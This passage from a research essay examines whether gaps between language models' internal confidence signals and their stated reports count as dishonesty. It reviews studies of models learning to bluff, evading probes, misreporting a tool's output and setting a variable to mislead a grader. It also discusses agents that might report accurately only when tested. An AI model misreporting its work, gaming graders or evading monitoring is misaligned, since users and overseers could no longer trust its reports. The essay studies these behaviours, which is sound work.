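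Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect, and suggest that the model mistakes effort for engagement and becomes more confident on hard problems. But their joint prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning. The effect may therefore come from the instruction to solve the problem rather than from solving it. The experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent writes its closing report after the work.

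### Steering the stated number

To find a direction for stated confidence, Miao and Ungar asked each question with 11 notes, ranging from "be very cautious" to no note. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model stated confidence below 25% from the average when it stated confidence above 75%, then averaged these differences over questions. Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty but not the effect of the notes, so the direction may partly represent having been told to be cautious.

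The steering equation is

h̃ = h + α · v̂, where v̂ = (v / ‖v‖) · n̄

Here v is the averaged difference, n̄ is the average length of the activations in that layer, and α sets the strength. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the percentage Llama-3.1-8B stated averaged 18.2% at α = −0.75, 45.3% without steering and 85.8% at α = +0.75. Steering had far less effect on Qwen on some question sets. For example, on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the same range of α raised Qwen's average only from 52.6% to 64.1%.

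The full method has two stages. First, the accuracy probe estimates from the question how likely the model is to solve it, and a correction fitted on separate questions turns this estimate into a calibrated target. Second, a curve fitted on those same separate questions gives the α that produces the target on average.

Suppose the probe's target for a problem is 33%. Llama's average confidence on MATH was 37.4% at α = −0.25 and 29.3% at α = −0.5, so a straight line between these points gives an α of about −0.39. As a simplified example with two numbers per activation, let v be (3, 4), which has length 5, and let n̄ be 10. Rescaling v to length n̄ gives v̂ = (6, 8), and steering changes an activation of (7, 5) to (7, 5) − 0.39 × (6, 8), or about (4.7, 1.9). Miao and Ungar steered the model only on the confidence-only prompt, so its solutions did not change.

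| MATH | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Mean absolute error, unsteered | Mean absolute error, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.202 | 0.105 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.400 | 0.093 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

Calibration error fell by a factor of about 3 to 11, while the paper reports a factor of 4 to 7. The Brier scores also fell, to between 0.021 and 0.035. They are not comparable with the Brier scores in other studies because they measure the distance to the model's accuracy over 50 attempts rather than to single outcomes.

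Miao and Ungar report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether steering makes the stated confidence any better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Across questions, the steered confidence should rank answers about as well as the probe that sets its target. It can't separate a right attempt from a wrong one at the same question, because the model states it in a separate pass without seeing any answer. It also adds no information to the probe's output. The experiment shows that researchers can make the model state what the probe predicts, which is different from the model using its own estimate.

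### Training the number

Training removes the need for a probe when the model is in use. In Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, the model earns a reward of 2p − p² if its answer is correct and −p² if it is wrong, where p is its stated confidence. If its true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

which is highest at p = q. A model that is right 30% of the time earns 0.09 on average by stating 0.3 and loses 0.27 by stating 0.9.

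On factual questions, this training cut the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating 35.8% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.230. The trained model's score is about 28% lower, so it learned more than its average accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that the training hardly changed the model's internal representations, and they interpret this as a sign that it sharpened a confidence signal that was already there.

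#### A pre-registered failure

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) fixed the procedure and success criterion before seeing any results. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. For each question, the number of correct answers set the confidence the model should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but counting correct answers requires an answer key, so the targets reflect more than how often the model agrees with itself.

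The planned procedure kept only questions where the model's most frequent answer was correct, to avoid training it on wrong answers. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, and the model learned to state high confidence every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The study then ended with a negative result, as the rule set in advance required.

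Cacioli then used all 2,000 questions in an unplanned analysis. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets scored 0.501. The trained model stated only 5% or 95% confidence. It was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Its accuracy still fell, to 49.7%. Before training, a probe on the model's middle layer had scored an AUROC of 0.837, so even the successful version's stated confidence carried less information about correctness than the activations did.

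#### Using a probe's scores as labels

In a larger study, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe on the activation between a model's reasoning and its answer. They used the probe to score the model's own recorded answers and replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score. They then trained the base version of the same model on the edited text.

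In one example, Qwen3-14B was asked for the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. It answered York with 85% confidence, but the correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's estimate was 66%, so the training text used that figure instead. This was better than 85%, but still too high for a wrong answer.

The ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on trivia questions like those the probe was trained on, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on three unfamiliar question sets. The model mostly learned which questions it tends to answer correctly. Among different answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for the second model, Ministral-3-8B. Labeling every answer to a question with the probe's average score for that question lowered the ECE on the unfamiliar sets further, to 0.099.

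Other researchers match stated confidence to an internal signal without checking it against outcomes. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) used preference training, which rewards one of two responses over the other, to match stated confidence to token probabilities. Accuracy stayed stable in one model, fell in a second and rose in a third. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes two methods, MetaFaith and RLMF, which use prompts and reinforcement learning to match a model's wording to the consistency of its answers. The wording can match even when the answers are consistently wrong, so agreement with an internal signal is a different goal from accuracy.

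### Training agents on the outcome of their runs

None of the methods above has been tested on an agent's report about its own run, and some suit agent runs less well than question answering. Miao and Ungar's probe makes its estimate before the model starts, which is too early for an agent's run. Repeating a fifty-step run ten times to measure how much its outcome varies would take a lot of compute.

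Hathidara trained an agent's confidence directly. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, did household tasks in ALFWorld and stated at every step how likely the whole run was to succeed. In each round of training it attempted four tasks six times each. If Y is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, a step with stated confidence c earned

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

A confidence of 0.9 received a reward of 0.99 in a successful run and 0.19 in a failed one. The training algorithm compared each step's reward and each run's outcome with the averages for the same task. Hathidara tested four versions of the reward, which also encouraged the agent to use the right format and to vary its confidence.

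The ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Most of this improvement came from learning the average success rate. Always stating 5.7%, the share of steps that came from successful runs, would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054. In the first three steps, where the success rate was 20.1%, a constant prediction of that rate would score about 0.161, and the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157.

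Ranking also improved modestly. In the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, while training on the format alone raised it to 0.708. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% afterwards.

Training mainly improved the agent's ability to predict which tasks it would fail, rather than which attempts at the same task would fail. Even at the first step, before the environment had responded, AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. For attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.606 before training and 0.585 to 0.661 afterwards. No version met the improvement criterion Hathidara had set in advance, although only 7 to 13 tasks allowed a direct comparison.

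The result was more hopeful in TextWorld, where AUROC among attempts at the same task rose by 0.070 over the first three steps (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.130). The gain faded to zero over the full run, so this training helped least at the end, when the agent gives its closing report.

### When training teaches a model to bluff

Training can also widen the gap between what a model's activations indicate and what it says. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies rewards for answers that a checker can only partly verify. In one task, a model reads a Python function and answers either that it is correct or that it is buggy, with an input that makes it fail. A program can confirm the failing input, but nothing confirms the answer "correct", so that answer always receives a fixed reward b, even when the function is buggy. A confirmed bug receives a reward r.

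If the model finds a valid failing input with probability p, looking for the bug earns p · r on average. To a first approximation, the model learns to look when

p · r / b > 1

and learns to bluff otherwise. Their 3-billion-weight coding model had a p of 0.735. If a confirmed bug pays 1 and "correct" pays 0.8, looking for the bug earns 0.735 on average, so the ratio is 0.92 and calling every function correct pays better.

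They tested this on two code models, on grade-school mathematics problems where "I don't know" earns the fixed reward, and on Datalog, a simple logic language in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything. Below 1, a model could avoid this only if training improved its success rate quickly enough. Raising the reward for finding bugs did not fully solve the problem, since at a ratio of 3 both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

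On the easier version of the Datalog task, a linear probe that Bottman and Oblomkov fitted before training could still recover the right answer from the activations of a model that had learned to bluff. This is the clearest case so far of an internal signal persisting after a model's statements stop reflecting it. The models are small and give a single verdict, but an agent that claims a task is complete gets a similar reward when the tests miss a failure.

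### When the probe becomes the target

If a probe can still read the right answer, developers may want to reward a model for scoring well on the probe. But the model could learn to raise its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people optimise for it.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project, found that training a model to raise a probe's score can make its answers less accurate. The model, which had 0.5 billion weights, had to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A probe predicted whether its equations were correct with an AUROC of about 0.98. When the probe's score became the only reward, that score rose from an average of 0.45 to 0.99, while the average score from an exact checker fell from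 0.57 to 0.32. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, every answer imitated the careful step-by-step reasoning that had previously accompanied correct answers, but the arithmetic was wrong. Multiplying the probe's score by the checker's score prevented this, because a wrong answer could then earn very little reward.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with a larger model, Gemma 3 12B. Probes flagged claims that were likely to be false, and the model learned to retract or correct them. Its reward included other probes' scores for these repairs. The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also labeled the probes' training data. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims on its own. Most of the rest came from inserting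 the corrections into the text as the model wrote, which made it more careful afterwards.

After the training, the probes still picked out good repairs, whether they used the activations of the original model or the trained one. Prasad and colleagues credit this to using only the activations of a frozen copy of the original model during training, so that the model being trained could influence its reward only through the text it wrote. They add that the model might still learn to evade the probes with more training. Yeung and Ramaswamy instead kept updating the copy that supplied the activations, so their model could also raise its score by changing the activations.

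The design of the probe seems to matter as well. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes two earlier studies. Cundy and Gleave found that training against a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up. Gupta and Jenner found that models learned to evade simple linear probes, but probes that weight the tokens or take the highest token score resisted evasion.

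Xi and colleagues avoided much of this risk because their probe scored answers the model had already written, so the model could not raise its score by changing its answers. Developers could do the same for agents by scoring recorded runs and rewriting only the sentence about success in each closing report. The trained agent would still repeat the probe's mistakes. If the probe had mainly learned which tasks are hard, the agent would learn to warn users about hard tasks but would miss unexpected failures on easy ones.

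## Whether the gap is dishonesty

Suppose the earlier premises all hold for some agent: a probe gives its run a low chance of success, the signal concerns the agent's own work, later computation uses that signal, and the agent still reports at the end that the task is complete. Calling that report dishonest is a further claim. People who make it may mean that the agent lied, that it produced what a good report looks like without regard to the truth, or that it sounded surer than it had grounds to be. A report can be dishonest in one of these senses but not in another.

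### Lying

Philosophers traditionally define lying as stating to another person something you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses the consequences of this definition.

Whether a statement is false does not determine whether it is a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he believes the man is with his cousins. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner has still lied. Similarly, an agent that reports success while believing its patch is broken has lied even if the patch works. If an agent sincerely reports success and its patch then fails a hidden test, it has not lied.

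A lie also requires a statement, so an agent that delivers a code review without mentioning the files it skipped has not lied, however misleading the review is. A true statement chosen to mislead isn't a lie either. Philosophers call this paltering, and an agent palters if it writes that every test it ran passed when it ran only the two easy ones.

Some philosophers think this definition is too strict. On one view, the speaker need only believe the statement is probably false, or have no opinion and assert it without qualification. This matters here because a low probe score looks more like doubt than like a firm belief that the run failed. *Lying and Deception* reports that others argue a lie needs no intention to deceive. For example, a witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant, without wanting anyone to believe it, still seems to be lying.

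### A test for lies

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) turned the traditional definition of lying into a test for language models. A model lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the reader to believe the statement.

Finding B is the difficult part. The researchers ask the model the same question three times without giving it a reason to mislead, and for yes-or-no questions they add two related ones. They count consistent answers as a belief and otherwise treat the model as having none. They obtain S with a prompt that gives the model a reason to mislead, such as a request for a press statement.

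One example uses the 2020 US poverty rate, which was 11.4%. A model that answers "about 11%" to the neutral questions but writes in the press statement that the rate was below 5% has lied, while a model that consistently answers 4%, including in the press statement, is inaccurate but honest. Ren and colleagues say developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty, and their results support the distinction. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Lie rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, both now old models.

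MASK does not check for intent. Each scenario has a motive built in, and MASK assumes that a false statement served it. It excludes omissions and does not count evasive answers as lies. It defines a model's belief as what the model answers when it has nothing to gain, so it tests for something like Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion but not their use criterion. When GPT-4o was asked afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether it had told the truth, its replies agreed with MASK in 83.6% of cases, which gives the labels some outside support.

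### Indifference to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshitter" as a technical term for a speaker who says whatever creates the right impression and doesn't care how things are. In his account, this speaker is no better than a liar, though a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. According to the passage from Frankfurt quoted in Language Log's post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a bullshitter misrepresents "his enterprise" but doesn't necessarily deceive us about the facts or his beliefs.

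Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that the word fits language models because they cannot be concerned with truth. They distinguish hard bullshit, which aims to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which involves no hidden agenda. *The Polite Liar* (2025) holds that bullshit doesn't require a speaker, and that any process that rewards convincing assertions regardless of their accuracy produces it. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues more moderately that models with suitable guardrails need not bullshit, and that how prone a model is to it depends on its particular make-up.

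Fisher's position is the more useful one for judging agents. If everything a language model writes is bullshit, the word can't separate an agent that admits to skipping files from one that doesn't. If models differ, researchers can measure the difference, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a way to do it. For many statements, they compare the probability p that the model gives the statement in a multiple-choice question with the claim y that it makes elsewhere (1 for true, 0 for false). Their Bullshit Index is

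BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average p for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average p for statements it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it claims are true.

Suppose p is 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 for four statements. If the model claims that only the first two are true, the averages are 0.85 and 0.25, σ is 0.30, and r is 0.99, so the index is 0.01. If it claims that only the last two are true, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01. The index is the same because a liar's claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do, and only the sign of r distinguishes the two. If the model claims that only the first and last are true, both averages are 0.55, r is 0, and the index is 1.

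The index is undefined for an agent that reports success after every run, because there are no claims of failure to average, even though such an agent's reports don't depend on the outcome at all.

Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models as shopping assistants, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. After the training, Llama-3-8B more often claimed, falsely or without basis, that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. The share of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the assistant had no information about the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it had information that the feature was missing or unsuitable. The researchers conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. The study covered only two small models and one deliberately narrow reward, but it shows how training can weaken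 the link between a model's beliefs and its claims.

### Stating one's real confidence

The last definition comes from a saying of Confucius. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) call a model honest if it answers the questions it knows and admits when it doesn't know. Nobody can look up what a model knows, so they approximate it by sampling several answers to each question. A question counts as known if the share of correct answers, which they call the expected accuracy, reaches a threshold.

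In one version of their training, the model learns to decline unknown questions and to state its expected accuracy before answering known ones. It might say, for example, that it is about 90% confident that George Washington was the first US president. Their honesty score rewards declining questions the model can't answer and penalises declining those it can. A model that declines 60% of the questions it can't answer and 20% of those it can scores (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7.

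This definition treats honesty as a match between a model's words and its reliability, so the model's beliefs hardly matter. A model that is sincerely sure of a wrong answer does not meet this definition, though it passes the MASK benchmark. Ren and colleagues would call the model inaccurate, not dishonest.

### Four cases

The table applies the four definitions to four kinds of gap between a signal and a report.

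| Is it dishonest? | Traditional lie | MASK | Indifference | Real confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confident wrong answer that a probe scores low | Only if the model believes the answer is wrong | Only if neutral questions bring out a different answer | One answer can't show it | Yes, if the model usually gets this question wrong |
| A stated 0.9 where the calibrated value is 0.4 | Only if the model's own estimate is lower | Only if neutral questions bring out a lower number | Yes, if it states 0.9 whatever the question | Yes |
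| A claim to have read a file that the agent never opened | Only if the model believes it did not read the file | Only if it admits this when asked neutrally | Yes, if it would write the same after any review | Yes |
| A tool result that differs from what the tool returned | Only if the model believes the tool returned something else | Only if it names the real result when asked neutrally | Unclear, since the report may follow some other evidence | Yes |

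The last column is strict because Yang and colleagues credit only a correct answer to a known question or an admission of ignorance on an unknown one. False statements fail whatever their cause, and so do lucky guesses.

Under the other definitions, whether the first two cases count as dishonesty depends on whether the low score represents the model's own doubt. The score may reflect only the model's past results, since a calibrated score of 0.4 means that 40% of answers like this one turn out to be right. If the model repeats its wrong answer whenever someone asks neutrally, then, like a person who is sure of something false, it is mistaken rather than dishonest, even if the probe's score is low.

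For a model to lie about its confidence, its own estimate would have to differ from what it says, for example 0.4 when it says 0.9. The experiments on Gemma 3 27B suggest that this is not usual, since the model's stored judgement of the wrong answers it approved was mostly favourable. Under MASK, there might also be no belief for the model to contradict, because stated confidence changes with the wording and format of the question.

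The claim about the unopened file is harder to excuse, because the agent's own transcript shows that it never opened the file. If the agent admits this when asked, MASK counts the earlier claim as a lie. But the agent may have realized it only when asked. In that case the claim meets the looser definition but not the traditional one, because the agent asserted without qualification something on which it had no view.

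Frankfurt's description fits this case best. An agent that writes the same sentence after opening 150 files as after opening 240 presents itself as reporting on its work, but what it writes doesn't depend on how many files it opened. In OverclaimBench, Grok-4.6 tended to leave the gap out of its report. That is not a lie under the traditional definition or under MASK, but it leaves the reader as badly informed as a lie would.

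### The tool that returned 492

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a real instance of the fourth case. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes misreported a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. In one test, the researchers gave it a mathematics problem whose answer is 491 and a tool that returned 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

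The researchers examined the activations with several tools, including a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into features that each tend to respond to one concept. Some of the features it found concerned bugs and deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model had intended to deceive.

Anthropic then computed an attribution graph, which traces how features at earlier tokens push the model towards its output. The graph suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, before it called the tool. When it came to write the result, attention to the tool's output favoured an answer ending in 92, but attention to its own earlier computation favoured one ending in 91 and had the stronger effect. Anthropic concludes that the model reported the wrong result for this reason, not because it intended to deceive.

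However, features for deception and mistakes became active after the model had written its answer. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe activations in words. On the token after "491", it produced descriptions such as "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies like "hmm, are you sure?" They conclude that the model recognised the discrepancy afterwards and interpreted its own behaviour as misleading.

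The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence that the model recognized its misreport. An activation oracle might label any such transcript deceptive, even one written by another model, because the mismatch between 492 and 491 is in the text. One of its descriptions was also of an assistant giving a subtly wrong answer, but 491 was the right answer and only the attribution to the tool was false. A user might also ask "are you sure?" about a correct report. Anthropic doesn't describe a comparison with a run in which the tool returned 491, which would show how much of the evidence is specific to the misreport.

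If the recognition is real, whether the agent lied depends partly on when it occurred. A speaker lies only if they believe the statement is false when they make it, so a belief that forms one token later does not make the statement a lie. The agent could still correct it, though. A person who notices a misstatement halfway through writing a message and sends it uncorrected has not lied by the traditional definition, but few people would call that honest.

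Whether the gap is dishonest also depends on exactly what the model wrote. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes what seems to be the same case. In the paper, the model correctly answers 491 but omits that the tool disagreed. In the system card, it falsely claims that the tool returned 491. According to the paper, the system prompt said that tool outputs were hidden from the user and told the model to report them accurately.

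### An answer the model had already rejected

Anthropic describes another case in which the answer differs from the computation. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched back and forth between two answers to a problem, which the researchers call answer thrashing. In one geometry problem, it repeatedly derived 24 in its reasoning but then wrote 48, and at one point said it kept writing 48 by accident. Its final response derived 24 in one line and gave 48 as the area in the next.

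The cause was a wrong answer key, which had led training to reward the model for answering 48. The attribution graph traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem. In both cases, the model gave an answer it had ready before doing the work, despite contrary evidence in its text.

The belief condition is far easier to meet in the 48 case, because the model states several times that the answer is 24. It still doesn't look like deception, because the correct value is directly above the wrong one, where any reader can see it. Philosophers who think a lie needs only an untruthful statement would have to explain why this isn't a lie, and it looks more like a slip of the tongue. The evidence of belief is weaker in the 491 case, but that report did more to mislead, because the user could not see the tool's output and had no way to notice the problem.

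### Tools that put activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also examined the 491 case with a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which uses two copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original activation, so the text has to carry much of its content. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The texts mentioned deception at the misreported answer but at no earlier token, which the researchers take to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

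The tool has an advantage over asking the model because it receives one activation from one moment, which gives it less material for drawing new conclusions. It also depends less on the model's willingness to answer truthfully.

Its limits are serious, though, and the researchers state most of them:

- **Invention:** The texts make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training. Claims about themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable than isolated ones.
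- **Extra inference:** The copy that writes the text is a full language model, so it could add plausible conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. Its initial training used another Claude model's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point.
- **Silence:** Some information may exist in a form that the tool can't put into words.
- **Cost:** Each activation takes about 500 tokens of text to describe, so covering every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Many agent runs are longer than that.

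Researchers could check the false claims about the input against the input itself. They have no similar way to check claims about what the model was thinking, which are the claims that matter for deception.

*Would this change your answer?* gives another reason to doubt these tools. Its researchers, three of whom also worked on the autoencoder, gave AI agents a transcript and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Agents that could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools' output usually described both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that might have caused it, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The researchers add that a representation of past deception could be very different from an intent to deceive, and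 the same uncertainty applies to the 491 case.

### Misleading report or broken gauge

The best argument for calling any withheld signal dishonest is based on its effect on the user. The philosopher Charles Fried held that anyone who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true. The user relies on that promise without seeing the model's internal signals. If the user installs broken code, it makes no difference to them whether the model suppressed a warning or never connected the warning to what it wrote.

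Some false reports of success may be lies even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. Some writers define lying as any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or to deprive them of true information. A thing can get its function from how it came about, just as evolution gave the heart the function of pumping blood. If training preserved a cheerful closing report because it led graders to accept failed work, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's o3, then the report's function is arguably to create a false belief.

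The argument against calling the gap dishonesty is that lying requires a speaker to believe one thing and state another. If the model computes its report without drawing on the signal, it has held nothing back. Similarly, if a car has a working fuel sensor but its gauge is stuck at "full", the driver may run out of petrol, but nobody would say that the car lied. Calling the gap a lie also suggests the wrong repair. An instruction to be honest would not fix the gauge, which someone has to connect to the sensor.

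The argument from the user shows that the report misleads and that somebody should answer for it. If one accepts the definition by function, it also shows that the model is dishonest, but only in reports that training favoured because they fooled someone. The comparison with the car is convincing as long as nothing else in the model uses the signal. If the model acted on a signal of failure while reporting success, like a car that drove itself to a petrol station while its gauge showed "full", there would be some reason to suspect dishonesty.

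### Evidence of deception

An agent would do the equivalent of driving to the petrol station if it used the information somewhere other than in its report. For example, it might tell the user that all 240 proofs are sound, then begin its notes for the next session with the 90 it skipped. The closest published example comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which used a macro in a task whose instructions ruled them out, and set a variable in its script stating that it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, texts from the natural language autoencoder described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's written output didn't mention this.

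This is stronger evidence than in the 491 case because the description covers the statement's purpose as well as its falsity, but it still comes from a tool that produces false details. A better test would be to change the model's idea of the grader and check whether the variable disappears. The researchers did something similar in a simpler setting. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a note in the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the autoencoder's text to describe a penalty, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. Odd answers became much more common. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public interface.

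If false claims of success are deceptive rather than mistaken, they should also vary with incentives, including whether the reader can check them. Advani's customer service agents rarely claimed success falsely where the customer could check the result, but the tasks differed too, so the comparison is loose. A better test would pause a failed run just before the closing report, then have the agent write that report several times, changing only what the reader can verify or the reward for success. Even a clear effect would leave some doubt about deception, because training may have taught the model to write differently for different readers without weighing the incentive at the time.

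If a model's false report becomes true when someone asks for honesty, that is further evidence that the model had the information. Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful, which raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2% and that of Llama-2-13B by 8.8%. With agents, such a request might only prompt more checking or make every report more cautious. For example, Kaddour and colleagues' bug-hunting prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence about as much for working patches as for broken ones. A fair test would therefore bar new tool calls and compare the effect on true and false claims. If the request removed only the false ones, the information must already have been available.

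*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) looks for the components of a language model that produce lies. It defines the probability of hallucination as the chance of a wrong answer to a plain question, and the probability of lying as the chance of a wrong answer when the model has a reason to lie, such as an instruction to do so. The experiments switched off attention heads, the units through which a layer brings in information from earlier tokens. Switching off 12 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the probability of lying to about the probability of hallucination.

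This shows that the truth was still available to the model and that a small part of the network kept it out of the answer. But the prompt had told the model to lie, whereas an agent may make a false report without being told to. The useful experiment for agents would be to look for attention heads whose removal makes false completion claims accurate. If there were none, the network might have no pathway from the evidence to the report.

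### Doubts that a model reports when asked

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models to rate how likely each of their answers was to be true (belief) and how firmly they could defend it (commitment). Another language model read the reasoning and answers and flagged the deceptive ones.

On two benchmarks where nobody had told the models to give false answers, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash reported more commitment than belief on flagged answers, by 0.03 to 0.31 on average. On the other answers, belief was about equal to commitment or higher. When the models judged the same answers in a fresh conversation, without the original instructions, they rated their belief in the flagged ones at 0.16 to 0.56 and in the rest at 0.77 to 0.81. Low belief identified Qwen's flagged answers with AUROCs of 0.884 and 0.864, and GLM's with 0.716 and 0.825.

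These models reported doubts about their own answers, which brings them closer to the traditional definition of lying than a low probe score would. The doubts also matter to readers. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment in 78% of comparisons. But most flagged answers were wrong, so part of the AUROC may reflect only a model's ability to spot its error on a second look. In a separate test, Qwen recognised 88% to 95% of its deceptive answers afterwards. Probes could detect this recognition in the activations, but Asad and colleagues found no evidence that it was active while the model wrote the answers.

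Asking a model what it believes can also mislead. Asad and colleagues tested models trained to answer falsely whenever a trigger appeared, such as a female name in the user's message. Versions of Gemma and Qwen with this trigger gave their false answers an average belief of 0.84 and 0.87. Without the name, the models would usually answer the same question correctly, so a test like MASK could record a lie where the model's own report indicates sincerity. The definitions of lying assume a speaker whose beliefs don't vary with context, but a model's beliefs evidently can.

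### What the user can demand

Whether a model can be dishonest in a way that deserves blame is a moral question. The answer may depend on whether models have intentions, which none of these experiments settles. Users can reasonably demand accurate reports either way, just as someone who buys a faulty smoke alarm can demand one that works.

For the stated 0.9, users can demand a figure that the developer has rescaled against past outcomes. For the confident wrong answer, they can demand a warning if the available signal is reliable enough to act on, since a weak probe would mostly produce false alarms. For the unopened file, a program can compare the agent's report with the record of tool calls. For the altered result, it can display the tool's output next to the agent's account of it. The last two remedies don't require access to the activations or a theory of belief.

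Developers may also have duties that their models lack. If a company has a probe that predicts failure much better than its agent's reports do, but gives customers only the reports, then people at the company are withholding the signal, which is an omission rather than a lie. If they also advertise the reports as reliable while believing otherwise, they are lying by the traditional definition, whether or not the model has beliefs.

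Whether the gap is dishonesty still affects what to expect from an agent. If an agent's reports are wrong the way a broken gauge is wrong, they will be wrong whether or not anyone is testing it, so ordinary testing will find the fault. An agent that misleads people on purpose might report accurately whenever it detects a test, and its test results would then be weak evidence of how accurately it reports in use.
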